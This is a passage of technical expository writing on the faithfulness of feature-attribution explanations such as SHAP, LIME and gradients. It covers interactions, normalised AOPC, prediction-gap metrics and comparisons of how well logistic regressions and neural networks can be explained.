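Here ℓ(f, g, x) is the error of g at input x. Han and colleagues' theorem about unavoidable failures shows that the error is at least d(f, G) in at least one neighbourhood. If f belongs to G, the distance is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

The distance depends on both f and G. A sharply curved function of one feature is far from every linear function but at distance zero from the set of all one-feature curves. If the mismatch view is right, some very complex models should get exact explanations and some tiny models useless ones.

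### Exact SHAP scores for additive models

The reason that SHAP is exact for additive models is simple. Adding feature i to a subset S fixes fᵢ at the applicant's value and leaves the average of every other term unchanged, so

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E fᵢ(Xᵢ)

for every S. These contributions are all equal, so the score is the height of feature i's curve at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. The shape of the curve plays no part in the argument, and it could bend a thousand times.

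Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, as a special case of a theorem that also covers explanations with interaction terms. They checked it on an additive model trained on US census data, using the default Kernel SHAP software. The approximate scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

Additive models can even be neural networks. A neural additive model runs a separate network on each feature and adds up the outputs, so it can have millions of parameters and still contain no interactions between features. Refaeli (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, describes a similar pattern for another kind of explanation, a minimal set of features sufficient for the prediction. Finding such a set with a guarantee is computationally intractable for general networks but more tractable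 for neural additive models. Refaeli's algorithms keep much of that advantage for networks with restricted interactions.

SHAP is exact in this sense only if the software draws values for the absent features independently of the ones it keeps. Suppose it instead draws values that tend to occur with the kept features, and the model is f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.8. Then v({2}) = 0.8x₂, and x₂ gets a score of 0.4x₂ although the model never uses it. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this version of SHAP needs independent features to recover an additive model. Even a model with a single linear term can therefore get scores that don't match its formula.

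The choice between log-odds and probability matters for SHAP too. Suppose an applicant's log-odds of default are −4, and heavy debt and missed payments each add 2. Either problem alone raises the risk from about 2% to 12%, but the two together raise it to 50%. The S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities has created an interaction, so the SHAP scores are exact only for the log-odds.

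Even an exact score gives only the curve's height at one value, so it cannot show whether the curve is rising or falling, as models A and B in the previous section illustrated. Calculating the effect of a change requires the scores at both values. In an additive model, their difference is exactly the change in the output.

### What tabular LIME does to an additive model

Garreau and von Luxburg derive an explicit formula for LIME's scores on tabular data. They assume that the model's output is bounded, that LIME draws many altered copies, and that it fits the surrogate by weighted least squares without penalising large weights or selecting features. They also assume that the applicant lies within the range of the training data. The standard software applies a small penalty, but they find that it makes virtually no difference with the default 5,000 copies, unless the neighbourhood is very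 narrow.

For an additive model, LIME's score for feature j depends only on that feature's own curve. If mⱼ(b) is the average of fⱼ over the copies in bin b, the formula simplifies to

βⱼ = mⱼ(applicant's bin) − average of mⱼ over the other bins

The neighbourhood width cancels out. Suppose that debt contributes 4, 1, 1 and 4 on average in its four bins, because the model predicts higher risk for both very low and very high debt. An applicant's score for debt is the average for their bin minus the average for the other three. It is 4 − 2 = 2 in the lowest bin and 1 − 3 = −2 in the second, whatever the model does with the other 22 features.

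Like SHAP, LIME keeps the features of an additive model separate, but it replaces each feature's curve with four averages, one per bin. This discards all variation within a bin, so LIME's scores cannot add up to the prediction for every applicant.

The grid of bins can also make the explanation of a linear model less faithful, for reasons unrelated to the model's complexity. With five evenly spaced bins, a linear feature's averages are proportional to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The feature therefore gets a score of zero for an applicant in the middle bin, however large its weight. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a linear model of ten features and evenly spread training data, where going from four bins to five brought every score close to zero. They consider this a defect, since a change in the grid should not remove a feature that the model uses from the explanation.

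### Two models with the same scores

Single-feature scores cannot express interactions between features. A two-feature example shows the problem by comparing f = x₁x₂ with g = ½x₁ + ½x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability.

At (1, 1) both models output 1. The average output of f is 0 unless both features are fixed, so SHAP gives ½ and ½ for both models, as it did when the features were on/off switches. But flipping x₁ to −1 has different effects:

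| Input | Output of f | SHAP scores for f | Output of g | SHAP scores for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | −½, ½ |

The flip lowers g by 1, and the score for x₁ falls by the same amount. It lowers f by 2, but the score for x₁ falls by only 1. The score for x₂ falls by the other 1, even though x₂ itself has not changed. In an additive model, a feature's score depends only on that feature's value, so the change in x₂'s score reveals the interaction, but only to someone who has explanations of the inputs both before and after the flip.

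A linear surrogate does even worse on f. Over the four possible inputs, f has no correlation with either feature, so the best linear fit is the constant 0, which has an R² of 0. The surrogate for g has an R² of 1.

The on/off product had an R² of about 0.67 even though its formula looks the same. Writing each switch as z = (1 + x)/2 explains the difference:

z₁z₂ = ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)

The three terms after the constant vary equally, and a linear surrogate can express two of them. The share of a model's variation that comes from interaction therefore depends on the values its features take as well as on its formula.

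LIME's scores for f at (1, 1) depend on the neighbourhood width. If LIME weights all four inputs equally, both scores are 0. If it halves the weight for each flipped feature, both are ⅔, and as the neighbourhood shrinks they approach 2. The scores for g are 1 at every width. The scores for f vary because, in Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for products, each feature's contrast between bins is multiplied by the weighted average of the other feature, which is 0 when all inputs count equally. Scores of 2 correctly predict the effect of flipping either feature alone, but they imply that flipping both would take the output from 1 to −3, when it actually stays at 1.

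Bordt and von Luxburg give the general rule for SHAP. Any model can be written as a sum of single-feature terms fᵢ, two-feature terms fᵢⱼ and so on, and each SHAP score is

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

with every sum running over the terms that involve feature i. SHAP divides each interaction equally among its members. A feature that takes part in several interactions with opposite signs can therefore get a score of zero.

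*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an extreme case of equal division. If v is zero for every subset except the full set of d features, each feature gets a score of f(x)/d, regardless of the feature's value. For example, if the model multiplies 23 independent ±1 features, every score at (1, …, 1) is 1/23, or about 0.04, although flipping any one feature changes the output by 2. The paper concludes that the Shapley value is conceptually limited for non-additive models even when the features are independent.

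Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class contains no interactions. The guarantee for classes without interactions only holds for someone who has scores for many inputs, because models A and B share a score at a single input. Enouen and Liu use the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, so they also count two correlated features that carry overlapping information as interacting.

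### Which property harms which method

The table below covers the three model properties that matter most here. In a smooth model, interaction is a kind of curvature, since the gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which changes with the input. The first row therefore covers only curvature within single features. The SHAP column assumes that the software draws absent features independently of the kept ones.

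| Property | Gradient | Tabular LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature within single features | Harmed: the slope holds only for small changes | Partly harmed: bin averages replace the curve | Unharmed: the score is the curve's exact height, though not its slope |
| Interaction | Partly harmed: it describes small changes but misses the joint effect of larger ones | Harmed: the surrogate has no joint term, and the scores vary with the width | Harmed: equal division hides the joint term |
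| Jumps within single features | Harmed: the slope is zero on both sides of a jump | Partly harmed: the jump appears as a difference between bins, without its exact position | Unharmed: the height is right on both sides |

A model can also have both jumps and interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a decision tree to a function of two features that is flat except for one raised rectangle. LIME gave the first feature a high score even for some inputs far from the rectangle, where the tree is flat, because those inputs fell in the same bin as the rectangle on that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, since inputs then line up with a raised region less often.

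*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements between explanation methods to how they handle interactions and dependent features, and describes explanations as additive and consistent when a model has no interactions and its features are independent. This claim is too strong if it includes gradients. Han and colleagues explained a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Both lists describe the model correctly, but they can rank the features differently, as SHAP and the coefficients did for the HELOC regression.

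### How linear trained networks are

If mismatch is what matters, it should help to measure it directly and not infer it from the type of model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, does this for linear surrogates. The method fits a linear function g to a trained network's outputs across the whole data distribution and calculates

λ(f) = 1 − E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ] / Var( f(x) )

Eshbaugh calls λ the linearity score. It is the R² of a global surrogate, and it can fall slightly below 0 when the surrogate does worse than a constant. The study covers three small ReLU networks:

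| Data | Units in each hidden layer | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: x sin(x) plus noise | 64, 64 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 32, 16 | 0.92 |
| California housing, middle 80% of incomes | 128 | about 0.65 |
| California housing, top 10% of incomes | same network | about 0.65 |
| California housing, bottom 10% of incomes | same network | 0.29 |

The insurance network is close to linear, even though it predicts costs better than a linear regression does (an R² of 0.87 against 0.78). It also has more layers than the less linear housing network, but the two were trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The housing results avoid this problem because all three rows use the same network, which has one hidden layer of 128 units. It was trained only on the middle 80% of incomes, and its linearity drops by more than half among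 the lowest incomes. Architecture is therefore a poor proxy for how well a linear explanation will fit. All three networks studied are small, so the results don't establish how linear larger ones are.

The synthetic network also shows how much faithfulness depends on the form of the explanation. A linear surrogate captures none of the network's behaviour. But the network has only one input feature, so it is additive by definition, and the feature's exact SHAP score at any x is f(x) minus the average output.

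Eshbaugh worries that people mistake faithfulness to a network for insight into the data. The insurance surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but its R² on actual costs is only 0.67, well below that of the ordinary linear regression. If the network's errors were unrelated to the features, the surrogate and the regression would agree in a large sample, so the surrogate has probably copied some of the network's systematic errors, as an explanation of the network should.

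### Whether interactions and complexity arrive together

Defenders of the complexity view can accept this argument but reply that it makes little practical difference. If deep networks nearly always contain many interactions, then complex models will usually have the mismatch too, and "complex models get worse explanations" remains a good rule of thumb.

Evidence from images and text supports this view. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) fitted linear LIME surrogates to four deep models, then added interaction terms to see how much the fit improved. For each model, they detected interactions around at least 80% of the inputs tested. Among those inputs, interaction terms cut the mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.024 for a sentence-sentiment classifier and from 0.25 to 0.16 for a 152-layer image classifier. These averages leave out inputs without detected interactions,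 so they overstate the typical gain. For one film review, which called the film "not so much bad as bland", adding interactions between words such as "not" and "bad" raised the linear surrogate's R² from 0.62 to 0.93.

Enouen and Liu suggest a simple way to check whether to trust SHAP, which is to train an additive model on the same task and see whether it is as accurate as the black-box model. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard 50-layer network identified 65.0% correctly. An additive model, which sums separate contributions from small image patches, identified 33.2%, and letting it use blocks of three by three patches raised this only to 46.8%. Enouen and Liu take the gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network.

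For tabular data, a few low-order interactions can be enough. In predicting the type of tree cover on a plot of land, a network reached 80.4% accuracy and an additive model without interactions reached 72.4%, so interactions mattered. But an additive model with a few low-order interactions reached 82.2%, better than the network. Enouen and Liu cite other work finding that single-feature and pairwise terms often suffice for tabular data. A bank's network may therefore need few interactions, though it could still have learned others.

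That last possibility is a weakness of the check when it compares accuracy. The comparison shows how much interaction the task requires, but faithfulness depends on how much interaction the particular model contains. Enouen and Liu also mention a more direct version, which tests whether an additive model can reproduce the black box's predictions.

Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction in four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar cases in the training data, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. Feature scores describe such a classifier badly, yet a bank using one could explain a decision completely by showing the few past applicants who determined it. This is the best example for the mismatch view, because the model stays the same and only the form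 of the explanation changes.

Some image networks contain less interaction than their size suggests. The usual measure is the mean dimension, which comes from splitting the variance of the output among all subsets S of independent features:

M = Σ |S| σ²_S / Σ σ²_S

Here σ²_S is the variance due to the features in S jointly, and |S| is the number of features in S. An additive model has M = 1. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) estimates M for the ten outputs of a neural network classifier, before they are converted to probabilities. M lies between 1.35 and 1.92 across the ten outputs and thirteen ways of sampling the inputs.

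These values allow for a good deal of interaction, even though they look close to additive. Every interaction involves at least two features, so the additive share of the variance is at least 2 − M, which is 65% at the lowest estimate and 8% at the highest. But the values rule out a network in which most of the variance comes from large groups of features acting jointly.

*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) tracks the same measure during training, in image networks of 18, 34, 50 and 152 layers among others. The mean dimension rises with training and then plateaus, and adding layers beyond a certain number doesn't raise it further. Training doesn't change a network's number of layers or parameters, so neither can account for the interactions the network gains during training.

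## The view that faithfulness scores cannot be compared across models

Both views so far predict that some models get less faithful explanations than others. The obvious test is to score explanations of a simple model and a complex one and compare the results. Sceptics object that the complex model's explanations may score lower because of the model itself, not because they are less faithful.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found early signs of this by keeping the explanations fixed and changing the model. The explanations were words that people had marked as evidence for a label, such as the insults in a Wikipedia comment. They used these words to test a logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model. They computed two scores: sufficiency, which measured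 how much of the predicted probability remained when a model saw only the marked words, and comprehensiveness, which measured how much was lost when those words were removed.

On five of six datasets, the marked words scored worse on sufficiency for RoBERTa than for the logistic regression or the random forest. The same words scored much better on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa than for the simple models. Some of the difference may be real, because people chose the words without looking at any model and RoBERTa may rely on words that nobody marked. But a model whose output barely responds to the text will also score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, whichever words are marked, because its predicted probability changes little when words are removed.

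A model's default prediction also affects its faithfulness scores. RoBERTa had learned to predict "no attack" even for an empty text. For a harmless comment in which people had marked nothing, the empty explanation got a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both scores by the null difference, the gap between the model's probability for the full text and for an empty one. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) adopted their correction.

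### Two linear models with perfect explanations

The null difference does not solve the whole problem, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with two very small models. Their subject is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a standard removal test for language models. It removes the N features of an input x one after another, in a ranked order r, and averages the drop in output over all the steps:

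AOPC = (1/N) Σ ( f(x) − f(x without the first i features in r) ), summed over i = 1, …, N

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when removal starts with the highest-ranked feature, so a high value is good. In this version, sufficiency is the AOPC when removal starts with the lowest-ranked feature, and a low value is good.

Both models are linear, with four on/off features that are all on. One spreads its weights, (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and the other concentrates them, (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Each outputs 1. The weights are also the exact contributions here, so an explanation that lists them is perfect for both models. Removing the features from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output as follows:

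| Features removed | Total drop, spread weights | Total drop, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Sufficiency is also worse for the spread weights, at 0.50 against 0.35. Neither difference comes from the explanations. The null difference is 1 for both models, so dividing by it doesn't change the scores. Edin and colleagues accept that it may be desirable for a model to rely on few features, but they think researchers should measure this separately. If a network spreads its reliance over more features than a regression does, its explanations will score lower on this test even if they are perfect.

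Interactions between features also affect the scores. Edin and colleagues compare an OR model, 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄), with an AND model that replaces each "or" with "and". Starting with all four features on, they tried every order of removal. The AOPC ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model, so the worst ranking of the AND model's features scores higher than the best ranking of the OR model's. Removing x₁ alone switches off the larger term of the AND model, while the OR model keeps that term until x₂ is also removed.

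The two models are equally complex by the measures from earlier sections. Swapping "on" and "off" turns each into the mirror image of the other. With equal weight on all sixteen on/off combinations, both have an interaction strength of ⅓ and a best linear surrogate with an R² of about 0.67. The gap in AOPC comes entirely from which side of the interaction the input falls on.

### How much the limits vary between language models

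Real models show the same problem. Edin and colleagues tested twelve public language models, based on four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and fine-tuned on five text datasets. For 339 very short Yelp reviews, they searched all removal orders to find the highest and lowest AOPC any ranking could reach. The upper limit averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

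Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The paper's displayed equation puts the upper limit in the numerator, apparently by mistake, since the best possible ranking would then score 0 and every other ranking would be negative. With the algorithm's version, both linear models get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 and a perfect sufficiency of 0.

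Edin and colleagues cannot search every order for long texts, so they use a beam search. It builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the B most extreme partial orders at each step, which takes about B × N² runs of the model for N features. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets. With that beam, a loan model with 23 features would need about 2,600 runs per applicant. The news dataset AG-News needed a beam of 1,000. They suspect that some features in AG-News affect the output only when removed together, but they did not test this.

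They then checked whether normalising changes the rankings. The table gives Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after. A value of 1 means that no pair changed order, and 0 means that half of the pairs did.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
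| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On Yelp, a correlation of 0.47 means that about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places on sufficiency. On AG-News, more than a third swapped places on comprehensiveness, but on SNLI the ranking of models by sufficiency did not change. Rankings of explanation methods within a single model changed much less, so raw scores can still help someone choose between LIME and SHAP for one network.

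Normalisation made more difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because, in long texts, many of the steps remove words that don't affect the model's output. For example, adding 96 zero-weight features to each of the two linear models raises their comprehensiveness to 0.990 and 0.996, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.006. A 23-feature loan table has far fewer irrelevant features, so the choice of model should matter more there.

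Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare AOPC across models, often to argue that a new architecture or training method makes models easier to explain. They think these conclusions may be wrong. The practice continues with large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers affects faithfulness. Each pruned version is a new model with its own limits on these scores, so the raw scores could change because of those limits alone.

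### The prediction gap has no fixed scale

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) has a similar flaw, which is easiest to see in a linear model. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to the k features that an explanation ranks highest. The average absolute change in the output is

σ × √(2/π) × √( w₁² + … + wₖ² )

where w₁ to wₖ are the weights of those features. Doubling every weight doubles the gap, although the ranking is exactly as good as before.

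In a logistic regression, doubling the weights and the intercept nearly doubles the gap for an applicant whose predicted probability is close to ½. For an applicant with log-odds of 3, a probability of about 95%, it shrinks the gap. The log-odds rise to 6, where the S-shaped curve is almost flat, so small noise moves the probability only about a ninth as much as before. The same correct ranking can therefore get a much higher or much lower score depending on how confident the model is.

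Agarwal and colleagues published prediction gaps for a logistic regression and a neural network on each of eight datasets, so a reader might compare the two models' raw scores. The table shows LIME's results and the PGI, the gap on important features, of a random ranking. A faithful explanation should have a low PGU, the gap on unimportant features.

| Dataset | LIME PGI, regression | LIME PGI, network | LIME PGU, regression | LIME PGU, network | Random PGI, regression | Random PGI, network |
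|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Adult Income | 0.126 | 0.230 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| German Credit | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Synthetic | 0.096 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
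| Pima diabetes | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Framingham heart | 0.042 | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.047 |

On all eight datasets, the network's explanations are more faithful than the simpler model's by PGI but less faithful by PGU. The two scores disagree because the network's outputs change more when its inputs do. Even a random ranking has a higher PGI for the network on every dataset, and nobody would call a random ranking more faithful to one model than to another.

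Dividing LIME's PGI by the random ranking's removes the difference in scale. On HELOC, the ratio is about 1.9 for both models. It is higher for the network on six of the other datasets and lower on German Credit. But the ratio still depends on how a model spreads its weights. In the example of Edin and colleagues, random orders average 0.625 for both linear models, but perfect explanations of the two models get ratios of 1.20 and 1.44. These tables can show that the networks are more sensitive to noise and which explanation method does best on a given model, but not which model the explanations describe better.

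### Coefficients or contributions

A ground-truth test avoids these problems of scale, but it requires a correct explanation to compare against, and even a linear model has two. On the HELOC regression, Agarwal and colleagues also measured feature agreement, the share of the most important features that an explanation has in common with the ground truth. Gradients scored 1.000, LIME 0.910, SHAP 0.195 and a random ranking 0.149. Taken at face value, these scores mean that SHAP is barely better than chance at explaining one of the simplest models in use.

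As with its low rank correlation on these data, the cause is that the benchmark treats the coefficients as the truth. Consider f = 2x₁ + x₂ for an applicant with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3, where both features have a mean of zero. The coefficients are 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. The contributions relative to the mean, which are also the exact SHAP scores, are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 × 3 = 3, so x₂ ranks first. For this applicant, SHAP would get a feature agreement of zero on the most important feature, even though its scores add up exactly to the output of 3.2.

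Coefficients describe how a small change in each feature would affect the output, while contributions describe why this applicant's output differs from the average. Removal tests can't show which ranking is right, because the result depends on the kind of removal. Adding equal noise to each feature moves the output twice as much through x₁ as through x₂, so the coefficients' ranking gets the higher prediction gap. Resetting features to their means in ranked order gives an AOPC of 3.1 if x₂ is reset first and 1.7 if x₁ is, so the contributions' ranking scores higher on that test.

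Edin and colleagues use weight times value as the ground truth for their linear models, while Agarwal and colleagues use the weight alone. Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark also uses settings that bring some methods closer to the coefficients. It runs LIME without its usual bins and integrated gradients without the final multiplication. Integrated gradients scored 1.000 with this setting, while gradient times input, which keeps the multiplication, scored 0.205, close to SHAP. The agreement scores therefore mostly separate methods that report coefficients from methods that report contributions.

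Contributions seem better than coefficients for explaining a decision to a rejected loan applicant. Shanklin and colleagues point to an example in the official interpretation of Regulation B, in which the lender picks the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score. That procedure depends on the applicant's own values, whereas coefficients would rank the factors the same way for every applicant.

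Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this last objection in general terms in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. They add that agreement scores are too coarse to distinguish very different models, because they use only the order and signs of the features. An explanation therefore gets the same score for models with weights (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01), although the second feature is almost irrelevant in the first model and almost as important as the first feature in the second model.

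Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, which measures how well the top-ranked features alone predict the model's outputs on real data. It needs no ground truth and makes no artificial changes to the input. AXE is a sensible way to compare explanations of one model, but its scores probably aren't comparable across models either. If a model uses all 23 features about equally, its top three will predict its outputs poorly, even when the ranking is correct.

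### Unfamiliar inputs and conflicting criteria

Removal tests also run the explained model on inputs unlike its training data, such as a loan record with a dozen missed payments and no debt. A regression adds up its usual terms on such inputs, but training hardly constrains what a network does with them, so the distortion can differ between the two. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested models that rely on a protected feature for real data but switch to other features on artificial inputs. PGU failed to pick out the correct explanation in seven of ten cases and PGI in three of ten, while AXE never failed. Training the model on masked inputs can reduce this problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with their model Steerling-8B, so that inputs with missing words resemble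 its training data. That should make removal tests more reliable for Steerling-8B, but comparing its scores with those of a conventionally trained model would mix the effect of this training with any difference in faithfulness.

Criteria can conflict even when the model and the input stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and three explanations of one prediction, and score each explanation in three ways:

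| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Drop when only the top two features stay (low is good) | Drop when the top two features go (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the drops from removing each feature alone, which infidelity tests in this example, but they do not show what happens when two features are removed together. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, because an explanation must be accurate but someone still has to decide what it claims about the model. Comparing a regression with a network therefore also requires a claim that means the same thing for both.

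### What normalisation leaves unexplained

Defenders of comparing models can reply that large differences remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, all eight explanation methods that Edin and colleagues tested had much higher normalised comprehensiveness for a BERT model than for a RoBERTa model. DecompX, the best method, scored 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Different limits cannot explain this gap, because normalisation has already removed those differences.

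The result gives little support to the complexity view, however. Both models learned from the same film reviews and have nearly the same architecture, so the usual signs of complexity would not predict such a gap. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of current explanation methods less well, such as that features act independently. That would support the mismatch view, but nobody has yet examined the models' internal workings to check.

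Normalisation also has its own weakness, as the OR and AND models show. With all features off as the reference, SHAP gives both models the same scores, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The models are mirror images, and the scores leave out an equally strong interaction in each, so a fair comparison should find them equally faithful to both. Instead, normalised comprehensiveness is 1.00 for the OR model and 0.73 for the AND model. Normalised sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.27 for the OR model and 0 for the AND model. The SHAP scores therefore look more faithful to the OR model on comprehensiveness and to the AND model on sufficiency.

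The perfect 1.00 is also misleading. Normalised AOPC measures how close a method comes to the best available ranking, so a method can score perfectly even if that ranking describes the model badly. No other ranking would do better on the OR model, but the attribution scores still imply that removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 0.35, when it actually has no effect. The complexity and mismatch views predict this kind of failure, so normalising can hide the effect that a comparison is supposed to find.

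The sceptics' objection applies less to the R² of a linear surrogate. This R² is 1 for any linear model, whatever the size of its weights and however evenly they are spread, and it is 0.67 for both the OR and the AND model. It does depend on the inputs (for the product x₁x₂, it was 0.67 under one coding and 0 under another), but researchers can compare two models on the same inputs. However, it evaluates only a fitted linear surrogate, and SHAP scores can be exact for a strongly curved additive model on which every linear surrogate has a low R².

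## Whether neural networks fare worse than logistic regression on the same data

Several research groups have trained a logistic regression and a neural network on the same records and scored explanations of both. Most were studying fairness, so they also asked whether explanations are equally faithful for men and women, or for people of different races. Lower overall faithfulness and a larger gap between demographic groups are separate findings, though readers often confuse them.

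Larger gaps in fidelity between groups for networks wouldn't prove that explanations of networks are less faithful overall. Suppose one surrogate reproduces a network's decisions for 80% of men and 80% of women, and another reproduces a logistic regression's decisions for 99% of men and 91% of women. The second has a gap of 8 points, but its overall fidelity is higher, at 95% if the groups are equal in size.

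### Overall levels

The most useful figures on levels of faithfulness come from Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They used four datasets to predict income above $50,000 (48,842 census records), passing the bar exam (20,427 law students), death (21,139 intensive-care patients) and re-offending (6,150 defendants). The network had a single hidden layer of 50, 100 or 200 units. They explained single predictions with LIME and SHAP, and imitated each whole model with two global surrogates, an additive model and a small decision tree.

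One of their measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher output to a randomly chosen person whom the explained model classified as positive than to a randomly chosen person whom it classified as negative. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect match 100%. AUROC uses only the order of the surrogate's outputs, so it avoids the problem of scale that makes raw prediction gaps hard to compare. The table shows averages over five runs, in per cent.

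| Data | LIME, regression | LIME, network | Additive surrogate, regression | Additive surrogate, network | Tree surrogate, regression | Tree surrogate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 99.9 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Bar exam | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 91.1 |
| Intensive care | 84.2 | 92.6 | 99.5 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Re-offending | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.9 |

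Explanations of the logistic regression were more faithful than those of the neural network in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 11 points. Balagopalan and colleagues write that overall faithfulness was above 85% for every model, but their tables include values as low as 84.2% for LIME and 73.4% for the tree.

The additive surrogate works on the log-odds, so every logistic regression is a special case of it, and its near-perfect scores for the regression were almost guaranteed. Its scores for the networks are more informative. The surrogate has no interaction terms, yet it ranked people in nearly the same order as the networks did, with an AUROC between 90.6% and 99.3%.

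The form of the surrogate mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On the intensive-care data, replacing the additive surrogate with a tree lowered the regression's score by 15 points, from 99.5% to 84.6%. The mismatch view predicts this loss, because a small tree can only approximate a linear slope with a few steps. Keeping the tree surrogate but replacing the regression with the network lowered the score by another 11 points.

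LIME's result on the intensive-care data is the opposite, with the network scoring 8 points higher than the regression. This could be partly because LIME's default bins replace slopes with steps. It could also be because the regression predicted death for only about 4% of patients, against 8% for the network, so the regression's AUROC depends on a small number of patients.

LIME's figures are weaker evidence than those for the global surrogates. Balagopalan and colleagues compared LIME's output with the model's output only at the input each explanation was for, and this comparison leaves out the surrogate's weights, which are the explanation. SHAP matched every model perfectly on this measure because its scores add up to the prediction by design, but arbitrary scores with the same total would also match perfectly.

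The networks also predicted the true outcomes less well than the regressions on three of the four datasets, as measured by AUROC (82.9% against 88.8% on the bar exam, for instance). The two datasets where the networks lost the most accuracy, the bar exam and intensive care, are also the ones where the global surrogates lost the most faithfulness. Overfitting may therefore explain some of the lost faithfulness, and a better-trained network might be easier to explain.

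For regression tasks, the R² of a linear surrogate allows a similar comparison. It is always 1 when the model being explained is a linear regression, so the lower values Eshbaugh measured for trained networks mean that the surrogate matches them less closely than it would match a linear regression on the same data.

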